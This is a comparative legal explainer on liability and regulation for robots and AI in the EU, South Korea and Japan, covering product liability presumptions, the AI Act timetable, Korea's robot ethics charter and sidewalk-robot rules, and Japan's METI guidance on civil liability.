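An owner injured by a robot can begin with the accident itself, because Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drives into its owner in daylight may be just as clear a case, but the company might reply that she stepped backwards into the robot's path.

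In that case, she can ask the court to order disclosure. She has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, for instance that the robot had avoided her for months and hit her a few hours after the update. The company then has to hand over the relevant evidence it holds, which might include test results and the robot's logs. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by closing a hearing to most people or blacking out parts of a document. It can also require the company to present the material in a form she and her lawyer can understand. This is a large change in countries where parties to a lawsuit rarely have to show each other documents. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules.

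If the company does not disclose what it should, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, including a requirement to keep logs. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Article 10(4) covers the case where the company discloses everything but nobody can make sense of it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her fall. According to the preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

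Article 10(4) is probably both the most important provision for AI and the vaguest. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may let claimants meet the test more easily. The directive does not expressly allow member states to vary the test, so judges may have to decide whether that wording is lawful.

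### The other firms she can sue

Suing an American company from Munich could be slow and expensive, but because the manufacturer is outside the EU, the woman can also sue the Dutch importer for the same damage. She can sue the American company's authorised representative in the EU too, if it has appointed one. If a separate firm supplied the faulty navigation software, that firm is liable as the manufacturer of a component. These firms are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to settle who bears the cost.

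If she had ordered the robot directly from abroad, there might be no importer or representative in the EU. She could then claim compensation from the fulfilment service, which stores and dispatches the goods. The shop is liable only if no responsible firm in the EU can be identified and the shop does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. A company that substantially modifies the robot without the manufacturer's involvement and then sells it is liable as a manufacturer.

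She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market. A substantial modification, which can include an update or the robot's own continued learning, starts a new ten-year period.

If every liable firm were bankrupt and uninsured, the woman might get nothing. Parliament had asked in 2017 for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but the directive does not require manufacturers to insure themselves, and Article 8 provides only that member states "may" set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone.

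### Which countries have acted

Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026. Hungary was the first to finish, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Reed Smith found that by late summer another twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

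Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), so the woman in Munich can rely on it. Austria is late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

An Austrian with the same injury could not sue a company on the directive alone, because a directive does not create duties between private parties. Austrian courts would have to interpret the old Austrian statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If that did not help the victim, they might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for being late to put the directive into national law.

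The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", a date that has since been corrected but still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Without the correction, a robot first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive, because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products from before that date. Robots already in people's homes stay under the old rules, though an update that substantially modifies one could probably bring it under the new ones.

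### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Product liability does not cover every kind of harm, and it does not make operators liable for misusing a product that isn't defective. Suppose a hospital uses AI software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The hospital ignores the developer's instructions and feeds the software out-of-date records. The software ranks a stroke patient as low priority, and she waits four hours. If the software is not defective, she has to bring a fault claim against the hospital.

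She may be able to show that the hospital was careless, but it is much harder to show that the software would have ranked her higher with the right records, because she cannot see how it weighs the information.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for claims like this one. A court could have ordered the hospital or the developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and could have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. It could also have presumed that the hospital's mistake led to the low ranking if the patient proved the mistake, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the software, and proved that the ranking caused her injury. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. Operators would still have been liable only for fault, but the Commission would have reviewed after five years whether some should be strictly liable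 and required to carry insurance.

In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. It completed the withdrawal later that year. Opponents had thought the new product liability rules and the AI Act were enough. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, wanted to keep it.

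National law therefore governs fault claims over AI, claims for purely financial losses, and claims by companies. The product liability directive does not change those national rules. The stroke patient's chances depend on where she lives. German law, for example, presumes causation when a doctor has made a gross error, but a court might not consider the hospital's mistake a gross error.

### What the AI Act regulates

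The EU's other main instrument, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), is meant to prevent harm and applies directly in every member state. Article 3 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" and a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops one, as Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* sets out. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the emergency department, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

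The Act's own term "operator" is broader than usual and takes in providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. AI systems are not on that list. The Act sorts them by risk, and the class decides what people have to do:

- Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, such as using AI to exploit a person's disability in order to distort their behaviour and cause them serious harm.
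- High-risk systems are legal but come with extensive duties. They include certain safety components of products, and systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage.
- Some systems carry duties of openness. Providers must make sure people know that they are talking to a machine, for example, and deployers must disclose deepfakes.
- Most other systems carry very few duties under the Act.

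Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties, including technical documentation and a policy on copyright.

The triage software is high-risk. Under the final text that the Council of the EU published in 2024, its provider must manage the risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and make the software record events automatically. The provider must also design the software so that a person can oversee and override it. Before selling the software, the provider must assess whether it meets the requirements and register it. Afterwards, the provider must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

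The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and make sure the data it enters are relevant. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it is a public hospital, it must also assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before using the system.

A company that engages in a prohibited practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

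None of this money goes to the victim. The Act can still help someone with a product liability claim, because a breach of its safety requirements can lead a court to presume a defect.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The legislators delayed these duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

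| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties of openness, including machine-readable marks on the output of new generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and the marking duty for older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as triage software |
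| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

The extra time for marking AI-generated content applies only to generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the deadlines for the other transparency duties did not change.

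The new prohibitions cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this. It also may not sell a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless it has taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to create such material. A designer who makes furniture adverts with a badly protected image generator therefore does not break the law, though the generator's provider may face the highest fine.

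The Omnibus also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The delay matters more for the stroke patient. Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act will not require the hospital to put competent staff in charge of the triage software or to check the data it feeds in. If the hospital is careless before then, her lawyer will have to rely on a duty in national negligence law or in the rules on medical devices.

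## South Korea's robot ethics charter and its robot law

South Korea passed a statute on robots in 2008, and since November 2023 it has required companies to insure the robots they run on public pavements. The European Parliament asked for compulsory robot insurance in 2017, but the EU never introduced it. South Korea is better known abroad for a Robot Ethics Charter, which the government does not seem to have adopted. According to news reports in 2007, the charter would follow a science fiction writer's rules and protect robots from abuse.

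### The news reports of 2007

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it would write an ethics charter for robots by the end of the year. The charter would cover robot development, user conduct, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots, according to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007). BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) reported that the charter would "prevent humans abusing robots, and vice versa".

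The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* predicted that the ministry would probably borrow from the three laws that the American writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. Asimov's robots may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. They must obey orders unless obeying would harm someone, and they must protect themselves unless doing so would break one of the other laws.

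In May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) described standards to protect "humans from harm and robots from abuse", which would "likely follow" Asimov's laws. The ministry planned to publish the charter online in early June and print it in primary school textbooks. The journal *Industrial Robot* then ran a note, *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), which said the government "has drawn up" rules "not for its citizens but for the robot population". The government had not yet published a charter, and the one it was planning was mostly for citizens.

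Asimov's laws are a poor model for a statute because they are instructions to machines, which a court cannot fine or imprison. To enforce them, a legislature would have to rewrite them as duties for the people who build and run robots.

### The drafters and their draft

The ministry's team seems to have grown. In March, BBC News reported that it had five members, including futurists and a science fiction writer. Two months later, Reuters described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists and did not mention the writer.

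Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, led the team of 12. He told the news agency AFP later that year, "Robot ethics are part of human ethics" (Dawn, *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*). His team wanted to keep robots under human control, prevent their illegal use, protect the data they collect, and make sure each robot could be identified and traced. These tasks fall to manufacturers, owners and officials. Kim said that military robots would need separate rules. South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun the year before.

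The ministry's 2007 draft had seven short articles. It asked manufacturers to build robots that protect human dignity, and made the manufacturers responsible for recycling and personal data. It described robots as friends, helpers and partners that obey people and must not hurt them, roughly as in Asimov's first two laws. Users were to respect robots as friends and not abuse or illegally modify them.

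The reports about protecting robots from abuse therefore had some basis. But the draft mentioned abuse alongside illegal modification, so the drafters were probably more concerned about people misusing robots than being cruel to them. They proposed no penalty for either.

The government's motives were largely commercial. Shim Hak-bong, the official in charge of robots at the ministry, told AFP that the charter reflected "our determination to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots". Min Young-gi, who worked for the manufacturers' association, did not oppose a charter but said that the industry needed practical guidelines rather than "a broad, non-binding declaration". Japan's industry ministry issued safety guidelines for robot manufacturers in the same year.

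### Whether South Korea ever adopted a charter

The early June date passed without the charter. When AFP spoke to Kim, after July, the ministry was again promising it by the end of the year.

Ten years later, SPRi, a government-funded software policy institute, reviewed the project in *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017), a study of the laws that South Korea would need for AI. SPRi concluded that the project had missed its goal. One of the project's aims had been for South Korea to propose a robot ethics charter at a conference of the IEEE, the international engineering association. SPRi thought that officials had dominated the work and paid too little attention to experts, and that engineers, social scientists and policymakers had not cooperated enough.

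According to SPRi, policy then made no progress until 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol and made AI a national concern. By 2017, work on an ethics charter had resumed. SPRi drafted its own, with about 20 guidelines for people who research, design, make, manage and use AI. It did not want the guidelines to have legal force because it thought the technology was too young to regulate by statute. It concluded that AI at its 2017 level could hardly have rights and duties of its own, but it left open the possibility of legal personality for more advanced systems.

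*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* gives the impression that the charter exists. It summarises research by Gal, who lists a Robots Ethics Charter "revised in 2016" among South Korea's policies and says that a government agency based its April 2018 ethics guidelines on the charter. This is hard to reconcile with SPRi's finding, unless the 2016 revision was a revision of the draft. That is the more likely explanation, since Korean researchers presented another revised proposal for a charter after 2018.

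In the October 2025 version of the statute, Article 18 still has the heading "Enactment of charter on intelligent robot ethics" (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The 2024 version of the implementing decree has articles on the charter's content and on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). The government has thus kept the power to issue a charter and a procedure for writing one. It has probably never used that power, although drafts have circulated for almost twenty years.

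### The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008

South Korea's robot law is the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008). SPRi reports that the country passed it partly to support the charter project, so it is the best place to look for any rights the charter would have given robots.

Article 2 defines an intelligent robot as "a mechanical device" that perceives its surroundings, assesses the situation and "moves voluntarily". In the English translation, "voluntarily" means only that the robot moves without someone steering it. Article 2 also defines the ethics charter as a code of conduct for "persons involved in the development, manufacture, and use of intelligent robots", so the charter would have applied to people even if the government had issued it on the day the Act came into force.

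Under Article 18, the government "may" enact the charter but does not have to. It "shall", however, prepare measures to make the charter widely known. The Act sets no penalty for anyone who ignores the charter.

The Act's title describes most of the rest fairly well. As it stood in 2016, it was a law for promoting an industry:

- The government had to write a plan for robots every five years, and each ministry had to carry out its part.
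- The industry minister had to survey the robot industry every year, and companies normally had to supply the information.
- The government had to prepare measures to help disabled, elderly and poor people benefit from robots.
- Investors could set up "intelligent robot investment companies", which had to put at least half of their capital into the robot business.
- Mayors and provincial governors could apply to build a "robotland", a robot theme park.

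The Act has detailed rules on robot theme parks, or "robotlands". The state could subsidise a robotland's public facilities and lease or sell public land to the developer. The developer could compulsorily acquire private land for those facilities and charge visitors for entry. Approval lapsed if the developer had not started work within two years of receiving it. AFP reported in 2007 that the government wanted the first park to open by 2012, and 11 cities and provinces applied to host it. The park at Masan opened in 2019.

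The Act created one new legal person, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement. Article 41 set up the institute and provided that it "shall be a legal entity". The institute compiles statistics, runs pilot projects and promotes the ethics charter.

The penalties in Articles 47 to 49 also show the legislature's priorities. In 2016, putting an investment company's money into the wrong assets could bring up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Opening a robotland before an official confirmed it was finished could bring a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won. Under Article 48, an employer was also fined if an employee committed one of these offences at work, unless it had supervised the employee properly. None of the offences concerned injuries caused by a robot.

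Parliament originally set the Act to expire on 30 June 2018, but has kept it in force and amended it several times. It deleted the chapter on investment companies, so most of the offences from 2016 no longer have a rule to enforce. In 2023 it added a chapter on robots in public places.

### Certification and insurance since 2023

South Korean law used to treat an outdoor delivery robot as an automobile, so it could not use the pavement, as Kim Bo-kyung reported in *"Autonomous Driving Robot with Safety Approved for Sidewalk Passage" Bill Proposed*. Companies could test robots only under a "regulatory sandbox", an official exemption for limited areas. In August 2022, National Assembly member Yang Geum-hee introduced a bill to let certified robots onto pavements. The amendment came into force on 17 November 2023.

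A restaurant in Seoul that wants a robot to take meals to nearby offices must use one that weighs no more than 500 kilograms and is no more than 80 centimetres wide, according to The Korea Times' *Robots slowly integrating into everyday life in Korea*. The robot's maximum speed is between 5 and 15 kilometres per hour, depending on its weight. A mechanical engineering professor told the newspaper that a collision at these speeds was unlikely to injure a pedestrian seriously. That is easier to believe of a small robot than of one near the 500-kilogram limit.

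The robot then needs a safety certificate under Article 40-2. It must pass all 16 test items, which include speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection, crossing the road at a crosswalk and staying inside the permitted area, according to Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. Article 40-3 covers the revocation of certificates, which is probably a more serious threat to a delivery company than any traffic fine, because an uncertified robot has no right to travel on the pavement.

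South Korea also had to notify other World Trade Organization members of the planned tests, since technical rules can keep out foreign goods. The notice, in TBT WTO Indonesia's *Public Notice on Enactment Proposal for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification*, lists the outdoor mobile robot under "Product Covered" and gives the objective as the protection of human health or safety.

Article 40-4 requires the operator to buy insurance. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act (Bill no. 2116941)* describes this as cover for any harm that a certified robot causes. Insurers had little experience of such robots, so the ministry asked the Korea Association of Robot Industry to help make affordable policies available by December 2023. In *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*, Shin and Jeong also reported that only two of the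 14 companies then testing robots were considering applying for a certificate by the end of that year.

If the restaurant's robot knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, the insurance gives her a good chance of being paid. South Korea has achieved this without making the robot an electronic person. But compulsory insurance does not decide who is liable, so unless the policy pays regardless of liability, the pedestrian may still have to show that the restaurant was careless or the robot was defective.

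### Who pays when a robot crosses on red

South Korea changed its traffic law at about the same time. Since 19 October 2023, a robot with a safety certificate has counted as a pedestrian. The change had little effect in the first few weeks, because the ministry did not begin looking for an organisation to issue the certificates until 17 November.

A robot that counts as a pedestrian has to follow the rules for pedestrians. It may not jaywalk, cross on a red light or travel in the road. If it crosses on red, its operator pays a fine of 30,000 won, which was about $23 when The Korea Times reported it. IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea* also reported that the authorities may fine the operator.

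South Korea's traffic act, which the National Police Agency (2025) administers, covers robots in Article 8-2, "Obligations of outdoor mobile robot operator". The article is in the chapter on pedestrians, but its duties fall on whoever runs the robot.

A 30,000 won fine alone might not persuade an operator to change its robot's software if crossing on red saves two minutes on each delivery. The risk of losing the certificate or paying more for insurance is a better reason to be careful.

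### Why a robot pedestrian has no rights

*Robots Want to Work More*, a column in South Korea's Asia Economy, welcomed the traffic law as the first step towards including outdoor robots "as members of our society". It described certification and insurance as the robots' own social obligations. In law, these obligations belong to the companies, not the robots.

Even before the change, South Korea's *Road Traffic Act* included baby carriages and wheelchairs in pedestrian traffic. The law puts baby carriages on the pavement because they move at walking pace and would be in danger among cars, not because they have rights. The same reasoning applies to a small delivery robot.

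Pedestrian status therefore determines only where the robot may travel and which signals apply to it. It does not let the robot own the meal it carries, sue a customer who refuses to pay, or claim compensation if someone kicks it over. The restaurant can claim for the damage because it owns the robot. If a driver runs over the robot at a crossing, the law likewise treats this as damage to the restaurant's property rather than injury to a person.

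Several American states have similar laws, and some of them use the word "rights". In Florida, a delivery robot on a pavement or crosswalk has "all the rights and duties applicable to a pedestrian", with some exceptions, including that it must give way to human pedestrians. The company that owns and operates it must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. A 2020 Pennsylvania law also treats delivery robots as pedestrians, and lets them travel at up to 12 miles per hour on pavements, a little faster than South Korea allows. In both states the "rights" are rights of way that benefit the robot's operator.

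### The AI Basic Act

The robot law covers machines that move, but not chatbots or software that sorts job applications. For these, South Korea has a general AI statute, usually called the AI Basic Act. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Assembly amended it before it came into force, among other things to define training data and to enlarge the national committee on AI strategy.

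Parts of the Act resemble the robot law of 2008. The government must draw up a plan for AI, which, according to the Vietnamese law journal Pháp luật và Phát triển, must cover training, funding and the spread of AI ethics, among other things. The government "may" also issue ethical principles for AI, the same wording the 2008 law uses for the robot charter.

Besides promoting an industry, the AI Basic Act imposes duties of safety and openness. Morrison Foerster's *South Korea* notes that these duties fall on "AI business operators". These are the companies, public bodies and individuals that develop AI or use it to offer a product or service. The Act places no duties on people who only use a chatbot, or on the chatbot itself.

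What an operator must do depends on the system:

- If a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, the operator must tell users in advance. It must also label what a generative system produces, and make it clear when realistic images, video or sound are artificial.
- High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Its operator must manage the risks, protect users, keep records and have a person oversee the system. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible.
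- The developer of a very large model, one trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, must assess and reduce its risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry.
- A large foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there.

If a Korean bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, without any human oversight, it breaches its duties for high-impact AI under the Act. The science ministry can investigate and order the bank to fix the breach, but can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry can fine a company without first ordering a fix if the company fails to tell users about the AI or, if it is foreign, fails to appoint a representative.

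The maximum fine under the South Korean law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines hundreds of times larger for breaching its high-risk duties, so a multinational company risks far less under the South Korean law. As in the EU, fines go to the state, and a customer whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected must seek compensation under other laws.

The science ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act came into force, which gives companies time to adjust. The first fines are therefore unlikely before 22 January 2027.

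## Japan's robot safety guidelines and its 2026 guidance on liability

Japan has never written Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, into its law. The claim that it did dates from May 2006, almost a year before journalists linked South Korea's planned charter to Asimov. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had announced that it would write safety guidelines for robot manufacturers, which it issued in 2007 without penalties. Technical standards, a traffic law for delivery robots and ordinary compensation law now give companies that make or run robots in Japan stronger reasons to be careful.

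### The guidelines of 2007

METI expected robots to move out of factories and into nursing, security and cleaning as Japan's population shrank. The Japan Times reported that manufacturers would have to give robots enough sensors to avoid running into people, soft, light materials in case they did, and emergency shut-off buttons. Christensen, in *Asimov's First Law*, called this a first attempt to formalize the First Law, or at least the part about not harming humans. Softpedia's *Or at least the first part of it* (2006) summed up the plan as "Do not harm a human".

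Unlike Asimov's laws, METI's measures were for manufacturers and do not require the robot to understand anything, so the comparison is misleading. A foam cover softens a collision whatever the software does, and a person presses the shut-off button.

The idea for the guidelines came from Japan's Robot Policy Study Group, which reported in May 2006. The group wanted designers first to remove as much risk as possible, then to add protective devices for the remaining risk. It also proposed a centre to collect and analyse information on accidents, and more study of how product liability law would apply to robots.

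A draft followed in April 2007. According to UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), which relied on The Times of London, the drafters defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is. By this definition, a cleaning robot that bumps into an ankle every week may pose less risk than a lifting robot that drops a patient once in ten years. The drafters also wanted every advanced robot to keep a log of the injuries it caused. Investigators could read such a log after an accident, but they would need a shared collection, like the centre the study group proposed, to find that the same fault had injured people in several hospitals.

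The final text set out general safety principles for all next-generation robots and did not require specific parts. Risk assessment was still its core. The drafters had also called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to write stricter measures, but the guidelines remained voluntary, so a manufacturer could ignore them without breaking the law. Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Consideration on safety for emerging technology* that companies were already selling service robots without safety regulations in place.

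Japan already had binding rules for factory robots. Kazuyuki Fujimori, of the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association, traces them to 1983, when the government added industrial robots to its workplace safety ordinance. An employer must protect workers from a robot in operation, for instance by putting a fence around it, and can be prosecuted for failing to. This is probably the closest Japanese law comes to Asimov's First Law, though the duty falls on the employer rather than the robot.

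### The man who kicked a robot

Japanese law also treats a robot as a thing when someone damages it. In Yokosuka, a drunken man kicked Pepper, a humanoid robot in a shop owned by the telecoms company SoftBank, and the robot moved more slowly afterwards. He told the police that he had not liked a clerk's attitude.

*Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots* (Weng, 2017) explains that a humanoid robot is an "Object of Law" in Japan, so the crime of injury in Article 204 of the Penal Code did not apply. Prosecutors could charge the man with damaging property, or with obstructing a business by damaging a computer. SoftBank, which owned the robot, could sue him for the cost.

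Weng finds this unsatisfactory for machines that people live with. He proposes treating service robots as a "third existence", still objects in law but with a different status from ordinary machines. Japan has not adopted the idea, which would not make robots legal persons in any case.

### How voluntary standards gained force

Kabe belonged to the Safety Engineering Laboratory, a non-profit organisation in Tokyo that began certifying service robots in 2005. No law required a certificate. A manufacturer submitted its designs, test records and risk assessment, and a committee of ten safety professionals decided whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

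One risk they considered was that a communication robot weighing 50 to 90 kilograms might tip over when a child hugged it and trap the child against the floor. Some manufacturers used a child-sized crash dummy to test collisions, as car makers do.

To decide when a manufacturer had done enough, Kabe and colleagues borrowed a formula from American negligence law. A manufacturer is not negligent for leaving out a precaution if

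B > P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a padded bumper costs ¥30,000 per robot and would prevent an injury costing ¥10 million. If the chance of that injury over the robot's life is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is ¥10,000, and the manufacturer may leave the bumper out. At 1 in 200 the expected loss is ¥50,000, and it should fit the bumper. For risks close to the intolerable level, the engineers were stricter and accepted a missing precaution only if it was impracticable or its cost was far out of proportion to the benefit.

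The committee also asked whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the danger. The engineers chose this test, also from American law, partly because they expected it to help manufacturers defend themselves in court after an accident.

The government then turned to certification. NEDO, its agency for industrial technology, wrote in its project plan for 2009 that private companies could not build a market for personal care robots by themselves. The agency wanted certification bodies, test laboratories and international standards. The project created a safety testing centre in Tsukuba, which, according to Weng, certifies robots under ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots.

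According to AIST (2019), a national research institute, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued that standard in February 2014, based on a Japanese proposal. The standard is for manufacturers. In 2019 Japan added a national standard, JIS Y 1001, for companies that use robots to provide a service, such as a shopping centre that runs cleaning robots. Its contents list, published by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA, 2019), includes leadership, staff responsibilities and risk assessment. An international standard on the same subject, ISO 31101, followed in 2023.

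Manufacturers have to follow ISO 13482 only where a law or a contract requires it, or where they want the certificate, although AIST says they are "required to observe" it.

A standard can still influence a court's decision. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) cites two district court judgments from 2007 that gave standards different weight. A court in Hiroshima presumed that a child seat's restraint had no defect because the seat met the Japanese standard. A court in Tokyo held that failing to meet a Japanese standard did not make a product defective, since such standards exist to make industrial products uniform. A certificate therefore gives a robot manufacturer a good argument that its product is not defective, but does not make the manufacturer immune from liability.

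Japan continues to issue voluntary guidance. In July 2026, its AI Safety Institute (AISI) published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating the safety of robots that use AI.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Japan did pass binding rules for delivery robots. An amendment to its Road Traffic Act, in force since 1 April 2023, created a class of "remotely operated small vehicles". These robots may be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high. They must be unable to exceed 6 kilometres per hour and must have an emergency stop button.

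A supermarket that wants to deliver groceries with such a robot must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before it starts, but it does not need a permit. Someone must be able to control the robot remotely. The robot must use the pavement, obey pedestrian signals and give way to people on foot. If the supermarket breaks the rules, the commission can instruct it to correct the violation.

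As in South Korea, being classed with pedestrians gives the robot no rights. South Korea is stricter about which robots it admits, because it requires a safety certificate, but it lets them go more than twice as fast as Japan does. Civil law, not Japan's traffic rules, determines who compensates a pedestrian whom a robot knocks over.

### The AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed a general statute on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. METI describes it as giving the national government the role of "control tower" and setting out the responsibilities of everyone involved. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with the government's AI policy. The government can investigate when AI harms people's rights, and can give advice and guidance, but the Act contains no fines for companies that disregard it and gives victims no claim to compensation.

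Japan's policy is to rely on existing law and soft law, and to consider new regulation only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to deal with voluntarily. Someone injured by an AI system therefore has to use the Civil Code of 1896 or the Product Liability Act of 1994.

### What METI's guidance is for

In April 2026, METI published its view of how these two laws apply to AI. Japan had few court rulings on the subject, and some people thought the uncertainty was discouraging companies from developing and using AI. A study group of academics and lawyers worked through hypothetical cases.

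METI says that the guidance does not establish new rules, and that courts make the final judgment in each case and may not adopt the ministry's views. A company could therefore follow the guidance closely and still lose a lawsuit.

The guidance is likely to matter anyway, because judges and lawyers have little else to rely on. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, which set out how companies should manage the risks of AI, are also likely to matter. They are voluntary, and breaking them does not prove negligence. But a company that followed them can cite this as evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that it took reasonable precautions.

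Article 709 of the Civil Code, the general rule of fault liability, requires a victim to prove negligence, the infringement of a protected interest, damage, and a causal link. A defendant is negligent if it could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it.

Under Article 3 of the Product Liability Act, the victim has to prove that the product lacked the safety it should normally have and that this caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. The Act covers only movable objects, so it applies to a robot with software inside it but not to the software alone. A Japanese user harmed by following a chatbot's dangerous advice would therefore have to prove that the developer was negligent. The EU's new directive, by contrast, covers software by itself.

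### AI that assists and AI that replaces

When an autonomous machine causes harm, there may be no careless person to blame, a problem that worried the European Parliament in 2017. METI deals with it by classifying AI according to how people use it.

"Assistive/supportive" AI leaves the final decision to a human, and METI thinks most AI is currently of this kind. For such AI, the law works much as before. In 2018 a court in Fukushima rejected a claim by a driver whose car was scratched by trees after its navigation system sent it down a narrow road. The driver could see the road and so had to judge whether it was safe.

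METI applies this to a haulage company that plans its routes with AI. A driver on a tight schedule hesitates at a road too narrow for his truck, follows the AI's route anyway and runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods. He is probably at fault, and if so his employer must pay for the damage. The AI company is unlikely to be liable, because it had explained that drivers must check the road. If the haulage company had ordered its drivers to always follow the AI, the managers who gave the order might be at fault too.

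"Dependable/substitutive" AI makes decisions in place of a person. METI sets two conditions for treating a system this way. It must be necessary, meaning that it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve if a person had to approve each decision, and it must be accurate and safe enough. The standard for now is a reasonable person doing the same work, but better AI systems may become the standard once they are common. A system that falls short by itself can still qualify if human checks bring the whole process up to the required level.

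METI compares substitutive AI to a cash machine. In 2003, Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a thief had withdrawn money from a machine with someone else's card. Because no clerk examines each withdrawal, the court asked whether the bank had taken enough care in setting up and running the whole system, rather than whether a clerk had been careful. A company that uses substitutive AI would likewise have to choose a suitable system, build a safe process around it and monitor how well it works, but it would not have to catch every mistake.

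The developer's duties become heavier because nobody checks the AI's decisions before they take effect. The developer has to design the system to be used without that check and explain where people should stay involved.

This approach gives companies a reason to make their AI better than human workers before it replaces them. If they automate too early, a court may decide that a person should have been checking the AI's work. But even a good system makes mistakes, and when one harms someone, the company using the system may not have been negligent.

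### The warehouse robot

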